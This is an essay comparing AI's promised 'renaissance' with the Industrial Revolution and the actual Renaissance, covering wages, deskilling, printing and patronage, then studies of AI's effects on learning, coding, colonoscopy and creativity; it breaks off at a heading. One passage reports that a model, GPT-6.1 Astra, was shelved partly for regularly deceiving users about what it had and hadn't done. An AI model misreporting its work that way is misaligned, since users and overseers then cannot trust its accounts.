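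Many handloom weavers kept working at home after the mills began to pay better. The historian Eric Hobsbawm thought they found factory life intolerable. At home they had decided when to work and how hard, and they worked alongside their families. E. P. Thompson, the historian of the English working class, wrote that a man who entered the mill became "a servant or a 'hand'". But Acemoglu and Johnson note that the mills had few openings before the 1820s and mostly hired women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control. The weavers' persistence is good evidence that they valued their independence, though many had little choice.

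Handloom weavers had no foreman or engine setting their pace, but their earnings kept falling. By the 1830s they were said to be working fourteen to sixteen hours a day, six days a week, for a fraction of their old pay. They were poorer than the factory workers who had to keep up with the machines.

Other workers fought back. Between 1811 and 1816 the Luddites, named after a mythical Ned Ludd, broke machines across the Midlands and northern England. In Yorkshire they included skilled cloth-finishers whom new machines threatened to replace. Nottinghamshire stocking-makers had worked with knitting frames for generations, and objected mainly to employers who used the frames to make shoddy goods with cheap, untrained labour. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812.

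"Upheaval and disarray" is, if anything, a mild description of the unrest. In 1819, cavalry in Manchester charged a crowd of perhaps 60,000 people demanding political reform, many of whom were angry about weavers' wages. From 1830 to 1832, farm labourers in the "Captain Swing" riots attacked the threshing machines that had taken away their winter work.

### Which workers lost skill

In *Human Capital Formation from Occupations*, De Pleijt and Weisdorf (2015) tested the claim that industry made workers less skilled. They used the registers of 26 English parishes to find the occupations of more than 30,000 men between 1550 and 1850, and graded each job by the education and training it required. The share of unskilled men rose from 20% in the late sixteenth century to 39% in the early nineteenth.

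Most of this loss of skill was in farming, so it supports Marx less than it first appears to. The chance that a man was unskilled rose by about 30 percentage points over the whole period in farming parishes, but by only about 5 points in industrial ones, which was not statistically significant. Large farms worked by labourers replaced small farmers and cottagers, and much of this happened well before the steam engine. In Gainsborough, for example, cottagers and smallholders had almost disappeared by 1750.

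Industry shrank some crafts. In the market town of Banbury, weavers fell from 9.2% of the workforce in the early 1700s to 5.9% in the early 1800s, and smiths from 4.8% to 2.8%. The share of tanners and dyers fell by two thirds. Over the same period, carpenters, joiners, turners and wrights grew from 11% to 14% of the town's manufacturing workers. New occupations such as engine operator and watchmaker reached nearly 3%.

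Wrights were craftsmen who built and installed machinery, including mills and their gearing. *The Wheels of Change* (2022) traces their skills to the medieval economy and argues that early industry depended on such people more than on schooling or literacy. So some of the most important workers behind the new machines were highly trained and hard to replace.

Steam engines seem to have increased the number of skilled jobs too. In *Human Capital Formation during the First Industrial Revolution*, De Pleijt, Nuvolari and Weisdorf found that counties with more steam engines in 1800 had a larger share of skilled workers. To rule out the possibility that skilled workers had attracted the engines, they used the location of coal-bearing rock, which made engines cheaper to run and which no employer could choose. The effect remained. In a VoxEU summary of the research, *Human capital formation during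 the First Industrial Revolution*, they suggest that unskilled farm workers moved up into skilled factory work.

Both studies are weakened by their reliance on job titles, which can hide large differences in the work itself. De Pleijt and Weisdorf give the example of a tailor, who might have made whole suits in the seventeenth century but repeated one small part of the process in a nineteenth-century sweatshop. They would grade him the same both times. Their parish sample also leaves out women and children, who made up most of the early factory workforce. They have good evidence that industry did not fill England with unskilled men, but much less evidence on whether the work inside the mills became duller.

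The same steam engines were associated with lower literacy and school enrolment, and with a wider literacy gap between men and women. One likely reason is that children could earn money. Because machines supplied the strength and skill, cotton mills could hire people who had neither, including eight-year-olds.

Humphries studied child labour through the autobiographies of more than 600 working men. She found that it rose sharply among children born between 1791 and 1850, especially in factories and mines, and that the average starting age was around ten in the worst decades. Many had started work because their father was dead, absent or badly paid. Children had always worked on farms and at home, where weavers' children wound bobbins for their parents, but in the mill they worked for strangers and had to keep pace with the engine.

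### How long the gains took

Allen, Clark and most other historians agree that real wages began to grow steadily in the 1830s or 1840s, around sixty or seventy years after Richard Arkwright patented his spinning machine in 1769. By 1900 the average worker could buy more than twice as much as in 1840.

Allen gives most of the credit to technology and investment, with some help from cheap American grain and the chance to emigrate. Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on new tasks and workers' power. After about 1850, railways and heavy industry created jobs in design, repair and accounting, while unions and wider voting rights helped workers claim a share of the gains.

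The dates favour Allen's account of how wages began to rise. Most urban working men could not vote until 1867, and unions had no secure legal standing until 1871, by which time wages had been rising for a generation. Workers' power may well have kept wages rising after that. New tasks could have helped from the start, since the railways were expanding in the 1830s. The lower middle class, which included clerks and shopkeepers, grew from 8.6% of families in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846.

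Life expectancy took longer to improve. In England, life expectancy at birth was a little under 40 years in the early 1800s, only about 41 in the early 1870s, and in the high 40s around 1900. In Manchester and Liverpool in the 1840s, it was below 30. Manchester's population quadrupled between 1801 and 1851 without enough sewers or clean water, and in parts of the town 33 privies served more than 7,000 people.

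Death rates fell last among babies. About 150 of every 1,000 died before their first birthday in the 1840s, and about the same proportion still did in 1900. The rate then fell to around 100 by the First World War. Deaths between the ages of one and four had already begun to fall in the 1860s.

Scholars have long disputed how much of this came from machines. The physician Thomas McKeown argued in the 1970s that people resisted disease better because they ate better, which would make economic growth the main cause. The historian Simon Szreter replied in 1988 that public measures such as sewers and clean water were decisive, and that townspeople had to fight over whether to pay for them.

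Szreter's view fits the delay better. Wages rose for some thirty years before life expectancy improved much, and the improvement followed large public works, such as the London sewers built between 1859 and 1875. But industry, which had filled the cities decades earlier, also supplied the steam pumps, iron pipes and national wealth that these works needed.

The law's effect is clearer for children's work and schooling. The Factory Act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills and appointed inspectors to enforce the rule. In 1842 Parliament banned all women and girls, and boys under ten, from working underground in mines. An 1847 act limited women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours a day, and an 1880 act made school compulsory up to the age of ten. Mill owners bought much the same machines before and after these laws, but the laws changed whom they could put to work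 on them and for how long. This supports Acemoglu and Johnson's claim that harsh factories were a choice.

### How many people were cogs

Most people in the Industrial Revolution never tended a machine. Crafts notes that textiles, metals and machine-making provided only 13.4% of jobs even in 1851. Far more people worked on farms, in other people's houses or in trades that machines had barely changed. Farm labourers had also lost independence, but usually because they had no land. A threshing machine was more likely to put them out of work than to set their pace.

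The factory hands fit Altman's description well. They were a minority, many of them young and female, and they had little say over their hours, how fast they worked or their safety. "Upheaval" better describes what happened to the weavers, and it lasted from about 1806 until the trade had nearly disappeared in the 1850s. The wider population had several decades of slow wage growth and dirty, crowded towns. Many who were adults in 1800 did not live to see much improvement.

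The two complaints also belong to somewhat different periods. Steam added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to British productivity growth before 1830. Its greatest effect came between 1850 and 1870, when it added about 0.4 points a year. So machinery spread most widely after the worst of the upheaval, and the people who worked with it then were better paid than their parents had been.

Higher pay did not necessarily make the work less mechanical. When Henry Ford introduced the moving assembly line at his Michigan car factory in 1913, so many men quit that he had to hire several times his whole workforce in a year. In January 1914 he roughly doubled their pay, to five dollars a day for those who qualified. Far fewer men left after that, but the line still set the pace of their work.

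## Whether the Renaissance expanded what people could do

Altman contrasts Ford's assembly line with the Renaissance, which he presents as a time when people could do more and decided more for themselves. Much of this view of the Renaissance comes from historians who lived in the industrial age.

### A picture from the nineteenth century

Some Italians of the period believed they were living through a revival. In the 14th century the poet Petrarch wrote of the darkness that had followed the fall of Rome, and in 1550 the painter Giorgio Vasari described a *rinascita*, or rebirth, of art. Both were thinking mainly of scholarship and the arts. In 1855 the French historian Jules Michelet used the word to name a whole age, which he defined as the discovery of the world and of man. Five years later the Swiss historian Jacob Burckhardt gave the idea its lasting form in *The Civilization of the Renaissance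 in Italy*. He argued that medieval people had thought of themselves only as members of a group, such as a family or a guild, and that they first became individuals in Italy.

Michelet was a republican who had lost his teaching post under Louis-Napoleon, and he associated the Middle Ages with priests and kings. Burckhardt disliked much of the industrial society around him. His Renaissance individual is close to the opposite of a cog, so it's not surprising that the period compares well with the factory age.

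The historian Ada Palmer, in *Inventing the Renaissance* (2025), argues that later generations built the myth of a golden age for their own political purposes. She writes that the Renaissance was "a darker, grimmer age" than the one before for the people who lived through it. In a 2020 essay, she put life expectancy in Italy at 35 to 40 in the 1200s and at 18 in its city-states by 1500. Such figures are rough, and infant deaths lower them, but plague and war killed a great many people.

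Open Letters Review's *Inventing the Renaissance by Ada Palmer* objects that the "golden age" is a straw man that other historians have already refuted. The objection has some merit, since Burckhardt himself wrote at length about tyrants and murder. But the popular image of a golden age, which Altman's speeches rely on, has outlived the scholarly one.

Burckhardt also believed that women of the period had equal standing with men. Joan Kelly-Gadol, in *Did Women Have a Renaissance?* (1977), replied that women had no renaissance, "at least, not during the Renaissance". She looked at how society regulated women's sexuality, what work they could do, what property and power they could have, how far they shaped the culture, and what ideas about women appeared in art and literature. She concluded that Italian women, especially in the ruling classes, had fewer options than before.

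She compares Renaissance women with the noblewomen of the 11th and 12th centuries, who could inherit and govern great estates. Those noblewomen also wrote and commissioned love poetry in which the knight served the lady. In much of northern Italy, power later depended on having troops. After her husband's assassination, Caterina Sforza held the citadel of Forlì while her enemies kept her six children hostage, but Cesare Borgia took the town from her in 1500. Most noblewomen had a more decorative role. Castiglione's *The Courtier*, a handbook of court manners, names about fifteen men and four women in the evening conversations at Urbino. Two of the women speak, chiefly to propose questions and games, and the other two only dance.

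Kelly-Gadol relies heavily on literature, which she admits can describe an ideal rather than how people lived. She says much less about women who worked for a living. She also concedes that the new schooling taught noble daughters Latin and the classics, though under male tutors who replaced the great lady as the authority on culture. In *Sur les traces de Joan Kelly*, Cassagnes-Brouquet, Klapisch-Zuber and Steinberg (2010) reread the essay as a founding text that also caused many controversies. Even if she exaggerated the loss, her question applies to any claim that an age gave "people" more power, because some may have gained power while others lost it.

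### Workshops, old books and new tools

Some people in the Renaissance could do things their grandparents could not. Painters and sculptors learned their trade in workshops, where a master trained boys in exchange for their labour. In his handbook for painters, from around 1400, Cennino Cennini recommends thirteen years of training, with one year spent drawing, then six on jobs like grinding colours, boiling glue and preparing panels, and another six practising painting. Michelangelo joined Domenico Ghirlandaio's workshop in 1488, at thirteen, on a contract that entitled him to 24 florins over three years.

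Apprenticeship was a medieval institution, and it worked because masters needed somebody to do the chores. A boy who ground the colours was in the room when the master painted. This kind of entry route could close if machines take over the chores.

The masters of the 15th century had more to teach than earlier ones. Filippo Brunelleschi demonstrated linear perspective in Florence in the early 1400s, and in 1435 Leon Battista Alberti published a method that other painters could follow. Perspective let a competent painter construct a convincing space that earlier masters could only approximate, and it took no task away from anybody. Brunelleschi also built an ox-driven hoist for the dome of Florence cathedral, with a reversible gear that let the oxen raise or lower a load without turning round.

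Brunelleschi's early biographers say that when the bricklayers on his dome in Florence struck for better pay, he brought in workers from Lombardy and took the Florentines back only at lower wages.

Scholars, meanwhile, were searching for ancient books. Manuel Chrysoloras came from Constantinople to teach Greek in Florence in 1397. In 1417 Poggio Bracciolini found Lucretius's poem on atoms and nature in a German monastery. A Latin translation of Ptolemy's *Geography*, finished by about 1410, showed mapmakers how to place towns by latitude and longitude. But the recovery was already under way in the 12th and 13th centuries, when translators put most of Aristotle into Latin, often from Arabic.

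A recovered text was of little use to someone who couldn't afford a copy. The Florentine bookseller Vespasiano da Bisticci recalled hiring 45 scribes, who made 200 books for Cosimo de' Medici in 22 months. That is about five months of one scribe's work per book.

### What printing changed

Johannes Gutenberg's press, developed in Mainz around 1450, cut most of that labour. A printer set small metal letters into a page, inked them, pressed as many sheets as he wanted, then reused the letters for the next page. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar 2011) reports that the price of books fell by two thirds between 1450 and 1500, and that printers had set up presses in 205 European cities by 1500.

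Printing automated the work of scribes. Vespasiano, who despised printed books, gave up his shop around 1480. But printing also augmented readers' abilities, letting them learn things that had been out of reach. Agrawal and colleagues describe the same pattern with phone maps and taxi driving. Printing also created new tasks, such as casting type and correcting proofs, and brought work to paper mills and translators.

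Some of the new books taught skills that paid. The first known printed mathematics text, the *Treviso Arithmetic* of 1478, was for young men going into trade. By 1550 printers had produced hundreds of manuals on subjects such as currency conversion, interest and bookkeeping. Thomas Platter, born in 1499, wandered penniless across Europe and started school at eighteen. He worked as a rope maker in Zurich to pay for books, taught himself Greek and Hebrew, and became a wealthy schoolmaster, professor and printer.

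Platter was exceptional. Economists had found no sign of printing's effects in national figures for income or productivity, so Dittmar looked at cities, which attracted migrants when they prospered. He compared 135 cities that had a press by 1500 with 360 that did not, allowing for differences such as size, ports, rivers, universities and secure property rights. Over the next century, the population of the printing cities grew about 21% more than that of similar cities. The printing cities had shown no significant growth advantage in the century before.

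Printers might have chosen towns that were about to boom, so Dittmar used each city's distance from Mainz to isolate the effect of the press. For decades, only men trained by Gutenberg's circle or its former apprentices knew how to mix the metal for good type, so cities near Mainz were more likely to get an early press. The method works if distance from Mainz affected growth only through printing. It gave a much larger estimate of 78% extra growth. As a check, Dittmar also tried distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and none gave a significant result.

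Dittmar concludes that printing accounted for between 18% and 68% of European city growth in the 16th century. There are several reasons to prefer the lower end:

- **The 78% is very imprecise.** The usual margin of error runs from about 1% to more than 200%.
- **Cities near Mainz may have been growing faster already.** The estimated link between nearness and growth was actually larger for 1400 to 1500 than for the following century, but too uncertain to count as significant. An earlier version of his analysis, which compared cities within countries, pointed the other way. The check therefore settles little.
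- **Some of the growth may have come from other cities.** More people died in towns than were born there, so a growing town needed migrants. Dittmar's percentages assume that printing cities did not slow the growth of the rest.
- **Population is not income.** A crowded city could be full of poor people.

The benefits also seem to have depended on trade. Among 45 ports, the 16 with early presses grew to about four times the size expected from the others. Inland, the advantage was around 10% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. A manual on exchange rates was presumably more useful to someone with foreign customers. The evidence is limited, though, because only 16 of the ports had early presses.

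### Who could read, and who got richer

Most people couldn't read the new books. The historian David Cressy used signatures to estimate that about 10% of English men and 1% of women could write their names in 1500. By 1558, the figures were about 20% and 5%. More people could probably read than could sign their names, because schools taught reading before writing. Literacy was higher in Italian cities. Paul Grendler estimated that about a third of men and an eighth of women in Venice were literate in 1587. Access to knowledge widened considerably, but only for a minority, which included far more men than women.

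Real wages in England fell during the 16th century. Workers had been unusually well paid in the late 15th century because the Black Death of 1348–49 and later plagues had made labour scarce. The population then recovered, from roughly 2.5 million in the 1520s to 4 million in 1600, and food prices rose faster than pay. In the series by Henry Phelps Brown and Sheila Hopkins, a southern English building craftsman's daily wage bought about half as much around 1600 as in the late 1400s. Later estimates show a smaller fall.

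Real wages may have fallen more steeply in Italy than in England. Malanima's *When did England overtake Italy?* (2013) found that Italian real wages were higher than English ones in the 15th century and roughly equal in the 16th. If English wages fell over that period, Italian wages must have fallen further.

Old wage records can overstate workers' pay. Rota and Weisdorf (2020), in *Italy and the Little Divergence in Wages and Prices*, point out that a widely used series for Milan recorded payments to foremen, who kept part of the money. But Malanima's *Prices and Wages in Italy, 1270–1913* uses Tuscan figures until 1605, so the problem with the Milan series doesn't explain the decline in wages before then.

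Rota and Weisdorf's own figures come from St Peter's in Rome, one of the great artistic projects of the age, whose architects included Michelangelo. They can calculate real wages there only from 1560, too late to show most of the fall. Between 1541 and 1810, four out of five workers on the payroll were unskilled, including labourers, sweepers and doormen. Stonecutters, carpenters and other skilled men earned about 50% more.

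English workers' pay thus did worse in the 16th century than in the Industrial Revolution, when even the most pessimistic wage series shows a small rise. The population grew quickly in both periods, but industry raised output enough to make up for it, which printing and the new arts had not done.

Property also became more concentrated. *Long-term trends in economic inequality* (Alfani and Ammannati, 2017) uses tax registers to trace wealth in Tuscany, the region around Florence. The table gives the share of wealth owned by the richest tenth of taxed households.

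| Place | Around 1450 | Around 1500 | Around 1550 | Around 1600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven rural communities near Florence | 37% | 41% | 41% | 49% |
| Arezzo | 47% | 49% | 48% | 57% |
| Prato | 54% | 47% | 43% | 61% |

The dates are approximate. The last rural figure is from 1570 and the last Prato figure is from 1621, so part of Prato's jump may have happened in the 17th century. The registers also leave out people without taxable property, who made up about a third of rural taxpayers around 1450, so the true concentration was higher in every column. The series also omits Florence, where the richest families lived.

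Prosperity alone does not explain the rise in inequality, since Alfani and Ammannati found that inequality in Tuscany grew in stagnant periods as well as prosperous ones. Its only long decline followed the Black Death, which raised wages and caused estates to be divided among heirs. Tuscan wealth was more evenly spread after the plague than at the height of the Renaissance.

### Patrons and makers

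Rich families spent some of this wealth on art. Through patronage, rulers, churches and rich families funded artists and scholars and directed their work, sometimes in great detail. In 1485 Ghirlandaio agreed to paint an altarpiece for Florence's foundling hospital. His contract gave him thirty months and 115 florins, required him to follow an agreed drawing, and specified blue pigment worth about four florins an ounce. In 1503 Isabella d'Este, the marchioness of Mantua, commissioned an allegory from Perugino. She let him leave out some of the minor figures but forbade him to add anything of his own.

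Patrons competed for famous artists, who could therefore refuse some work. Isabella spent years asking Leonardo da Vinci for a painted portrait and got only a drawing. Michelangelo walked out on Pope Julius II in 1506, though the pope soon had him back at work. Lesser painters took the commissions they could get. Their work reflected the tastes of those who paid for it, so they made many altarpieces and family chapels but very little that a farm labourer might have asked for. Kelly-Gadol notes that even noblewomen's commissions showed no consistent connection with their concerns as women.

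A painter under contract still had more control over his work than a mill worker did. The patron chose the subject and often the materials, but the master ran his own workshop, set its pace and decided how to do the job. In a mill, the owner controlled all of this. The difference is probably the best historical support for Altman's contrast, although it applies to a small group of skilled men. It also concerns control over how people work, while critics who compare AI companies to the Medici are mainly worried about control over what gets made.

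### An upheaval of its own

The Renaissance also had plenty of the "upheaval and disarray" that Altman associates with industry. France invaded Italy in 1494, starting wars that lasted until 1559. Spanish troops sacked Prato in 1512 and killed many of its people, and the emperor Charles V's unpaid army did the same to Rome in 1527. Spain expelled its Jews in 1492, and Venice confined its Jewish residents to a ghetto in 1516.

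The press contributed to some of the violence. Martin Luther's attack on the Catholic Church, which began in 1517, was the first major attempt to build a mass movement with printed pamphlets, and historians doubt that the Reformation could have spread without them. The German Peasants' War of 1524–25, in which rebels drew on the new religious ideas, may have killed 100,000 people. Religious wars began in France in 1562. Printers also published more than a dozen editions of the *Malleus Maleficarum*, a manual for prosecuting witches, between 1486 and 1520.

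Rulers and churches tried to regain control of what people read. The French authorities executed the printer and scholar Étienne Dolet in 1546 and burned his body with his books. In 1559 Pope Paul IV issued an index of books that Catholics could not own or read.

Dittmar argues that economists can't treat the religious wars as an accident that interrupted the benefits of printing. In the Netherlands, which saw heavy fighting, cities with early presses grew more slowly in the 16th century than those without. During the Thirty Years War, from 1618 to 1648, the output of German presses fell by about 80%. Cheap pamphlets had helped create the religious divisions behind that war, and printing could not have spread bookkeeping manuals without also spreading those pamphlets.

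### What a comparison with AI can borrow

The comparison works best for access to knowledge. Platter could teach himself Greek because books had become cheap, and someone with an AI tutor may be able to do something similar today. Perspective and the hoist are reasonable precedents for tools that let skilled people attempt more. But Renaissance readers had to learn a skill to benefit from it. A merchant used an arithmetic manual to learn how to calculate interest, whereas an AI agent can do the calculation for its user.

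Cheap books also depended on competition among many printers. A full set of equipment cost a craftsman four to ten years' wages, but no guild or government kept newcomers out in the early decades. Dittmar's *New media, competition and growth* covers more than 7,000 printing firms in over 300 cities. When an owner died early, the firm's output fell sharply, but more competitors entered the city's market, and the increase in competition lasted. A technology that only a few firms can afford to develop might not spread knowledge as cheaply.

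The Renaissance offers no precedent for broad prosperity or a calm transition. Its new knowledge eventually fed into science and industry, but this did not help a labourer in 1600. English builders did not regain the buying power of their late 15th-century predecessors until the 19th century, after factories had arrived.

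## What AI does to people's skill, creativity and discovery

Someone can benefit from an AI agent without learning anything, whereas a Renaissance merchant had to learn from an arithmetic manual to benefit from it. People can therefore get more done with AI while their own abilities stay the same or decline. Researchers have to test people both with and without AI to find out whether this happens.

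### Dots and the AI research intern

At DevDay, OpenAI launched Dots, agents that work inside ChatGPT. *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026) describes them as persistent, meaning that they keep the context of earlier work and continue it over time. An ordinary chatbot waits for a question, but a dot can keep working while its owner is asleep because it runs on its own cloud computer (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*).

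*OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) describes what a dot did for Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, when he tried it. The dot turned down a radio invitation that clashed with his calendar, drafted an email to a lawyer about holiday policy, and answered a bookkeeper's questions. To help with an insurance broker's form, it found the lease, searched city websites and checked budget documents. Few people would insist on doing this work themselves. If dots did nothing else, they would be decent evidence for Altman's view that AI can take over chores and leave people the rest.

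Altman said on stage that he uses a dot to cure himself of phone addiction. Checking notifications every morning had made his brain feel polluted, and now the agent sorts his messages and picks out what deserves his attention.

The Polish columnist Dariusz Hałas sees always-on AI agents as the opposite of a Renaissance. In iMagazine's *Renesans według Altmana, czyli jak dobrowolnie fundujemy sobie „Idiocracy”* (2026), he argues that people scrolling through a feed at least decide when to stop and look, and that an agent takes away even that decision. In his account, the agent reduces an impatient message from a business partner, or a long and boring contract, to three flat bullet points, and its owner becomes a biological "Approve" button for decisions whose grounds he has never seen. Hałas argues that thinking, like a muscle, wastes away without use, and asks how many of his readers still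 know their closest friends' phone numbers. He writes that people in the Renaissance had to mix paints, learn anatomy by dissecting corpses and struggle through difficult treatises.

One reply to Hałas's objection is that attention is limited and most notifications waste it. Renaissance masters also delegated their chores, though to apprentices who were learning the trade. Altman handled his own messages for decades before delegating them, so he probably loses little by it. The objection is much stronger for a graduate who has never read a whole contract.

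Hałas is also right that a filter can leave out the one thing that mattered without its owner finding out. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. Dots run on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI says behaves much better, but someone who never opens the original messages has to take that on trust.

But he has no evidence that dots weaken anyone's thinking, and he could hardly have had any, since the product was five days old when his column appeared.

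The "AI research intern" takes over more interesting work. OpenAI had predicted a year earlier that it would have one within twelve months, and Altman told the developers that the company had reached that goal a few weeks before the conference. Constantin reported that Tejal Patwardhan, a research lead at OpenAI, said its models now finish more than a third of day-long research tasks unaided. A scientist who can hand over a day's work in the morning and often find it done by evening can try many more ideas. She still has to decide which ideas are worth a day's work, and to fix or redo the tasks that fail.

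The word "intern" is slightly misleading. A laboratory takes on a human intern partly for the work and partly because she may become a researcher. An AI intern does the work, but no junior person learns by doing it.

### Performance with the tool and skill without it

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiments on this, three randomised trials with 1,222 people in total. In the first, 354 Americans worked through fifteen fraction problems. About half had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first twelve and could get the answer by asking. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everybody did the last three alone.

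People did better while they had the AI. Once it was gone, they solved 57% of the problems and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% for people who had worked alone throughout.

The first trial was flawed because Liu and colleagues excluded anybody who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. This removed weak students from the group without AI but kept those who had passed with the AI's help. In the second trial, with 667 people, they based exclusions on a test at the start. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71% against 77%), which is the more reliable figure, and the difference in skipping was not statistically significant. A third trial, on reading comprehension, produced the same general pattern.

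How people used the AI seems to have mattered. In the second trial, 61% said they had mainly asked the AI for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. Those who had the AI but didn't use it solved 89%, which suggests that the differences are partly due to what kind of person asks for answers. The groups had scored about the same on a test at the start, but it had three easy problems, so it couldn't measure determination well.

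Participants also earned about three dollars whether or not they got anything right, so they lost no money by giving up. The group without AI had just practised on a dozen problems. The trials are therefore better evidence that AI can replace useful practice than that fifteen minutes with a chatbot damages the mind.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Bastani and colleagues, followed nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school through several mathematics sessions. Students who practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems than students who had only their books and notes, but 17% lower in the exam that followed, which everyone took without AI. Another group used a version that gave hints prepared with teachers' help and withheld the answers. They scored 127% higher in practice than the students with only books and notes,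 and about the same in the exam.

The hints prevented the harm but did not leave students better at mathematics. A more carefully built tutor at Harvard did teach students more. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025), 194 physics students took one lesson with an AI tutor and another in a well-run class. They learned about twice as much from the tutor, in less time. The tutor took them through each problem step by step without giving away the whole solution. They took the test without AI, but soon after the lesson, so it doesn't show how much they remembered a month later.

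### Learning to code

Professionals have to learn on the job too. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 software developers who knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half of them had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Afterwards, all of them took a quiz without AI that tested whether they understood the concepts, could read code and could find errors in it.

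The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without it, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. The gap was largest on finding errors, probably because developers without AI made more mistakes and had to fix them. The AI did not save significant time on average, since some participants spent up to eleven minutes writing their questions. Anthropic, which published these results, sells AI coding tools.

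Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the developers who had AI by how they used it:

| Use of the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked how the code worked | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
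| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The groups are tiny, and the developers chose how to use the assistant, so the table is more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for drawing conclusions. But its pattern for people who ask for answers is consistent with what Liu and colleagues found. Most of the developers who used AI thoughtfully also ended up close to the 67% that developers without it reached, and only two did clearly better.

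People may find it hard to choose to work more slowly without AI. In two early pilots, Shen and Tamkin told one group to work without AI, and between a quarter and a third of that group used it anyway.

Shen and Tamkin argue that somebody has to catch the AI's mistakes, which takes the skill the AI group failed to acquire. A defender of AI agents could say that a developer no longer needs to know Trio if an agent can write the code, just as a shopkeeper with a calculator no longer needs long division. Shen and Tamkin's argument gets weaker as models improve and agents make fewer mistakes, except in work such as aviation or medicine, where one unnoticed mistake can kill people. They also expect agents to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did, because an agent's user doesn't even have to think up good questions.

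Writing and office work show a milder pattern. Shen and Tamkin describe experiments by Wu and colleagues in which people used AI to write texts such as Facebook posts, performance reviews and welcoming emails. The texts were better, but the improvement did not carry over to the next task, which people did alone. Wiles and colleagues gave AI to consultants with no technical background and found that it worked like an exoskeleton. The AI let the consultants do data science that had been out of their reach, but they lost that ability when they no longer had it.

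Nobody knows how far these results extend to the hundreds of millions of people who use AI every week. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why. AI companies have enormous amounts of data on what people do with their products, but the data show only how people use the skills they have, not whether they are learning new ones. Experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups and usually for about an hour.

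### Doctors who lose the AI

Studies of colonoscopy have followed working professionals for much longer. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths called polyps, some of which can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. The review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that doctors in many randomised trials detected more growths, especially very small ones, while using the software.

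The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that introduced such software. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in only 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI, which would mean missing an adenoma in about one more patient in seventeen.

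The doctors may have grown used to relying on the software to show them where to look. But the study compared 1,443 procedures from two consecutive periods, so the patients may also have been different. For example, doctors who have the AI might save it for the patients they are most worried about.

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, had 13 doctors work without AI, then with it, then without it again, over 5,013 procedures. They counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres:

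| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI made the less experienced doctors better while they had it, but the trial provides no clear evidence that it taught them anything. Although they seemed to keep more than half of their improvement, three of the seven did 25 procedures or fewer in the last period, and those three had found polyps less often than the others from the start. Once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between the doctors, the gap between the first and last periods almost disappeared.

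The experienced Norwegians lost no measurable skill, but the AI had not helped them, so perhaps they never came to rely on it. The trial also does not rule out a loss somewhat smaller than the Polish one. Deskilling (the loss of skill when a machine takes over the skilled part) is a real possibility among doctors but far from proven. Neither study gives any sign that using the AI made doctors better at working without it.

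### Better stories that are more alike

At the UN, Altman promised a renaissance of creativity as well as discovery. Here AI seems to help individuals and reduce variety among them.

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write a story of about eight sentences. Some could first ask GPT-4 for up to five ideas. Six hundred other people then rated the stories. Stories written with five AI ideas available scored about 8% higher for novelty and 9% higher for usefulness than those written without AI. Usefulness included things like whether a publisher might want the story. The gains were largest for people who had done poorly on a creativity test and small for those who had done well. But the stories written with AI ideas were more similar to one another than those people wrote alone.

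Later experiments found similar results. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People working with AI produced slightly more creative work than people working alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but their work was also less diverse, and that effect was about three times as large.

The shared style can also be that of a particular culture. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles*, had 118 people in India and the United States write about subjects such as their favourite food or festival. When an AI suggested how to finish their sentences, the Indians wrote more like the Americans.

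Each writer still has a reason to accept the help, because it improves her own story and her choice barely affects the variety of stories overall. Renaissance painters borrowed heavily too. Vasari tells how younger artists in Florence mocked Perugino for repeating the same figures. They could do so because Florence had other workshops with other habits, and Venice had different ones again. Hundreds of millions of people now get ideas from a handful of models. Companies could probably make those models more varied, and writers can ask for stranger ideas, so the sameness may not last. Most of these experiments involved short texts by people with no particular ambition to write, so they are weak evidence of what a good novelist could do with years of practice.

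### Navier–Stokes

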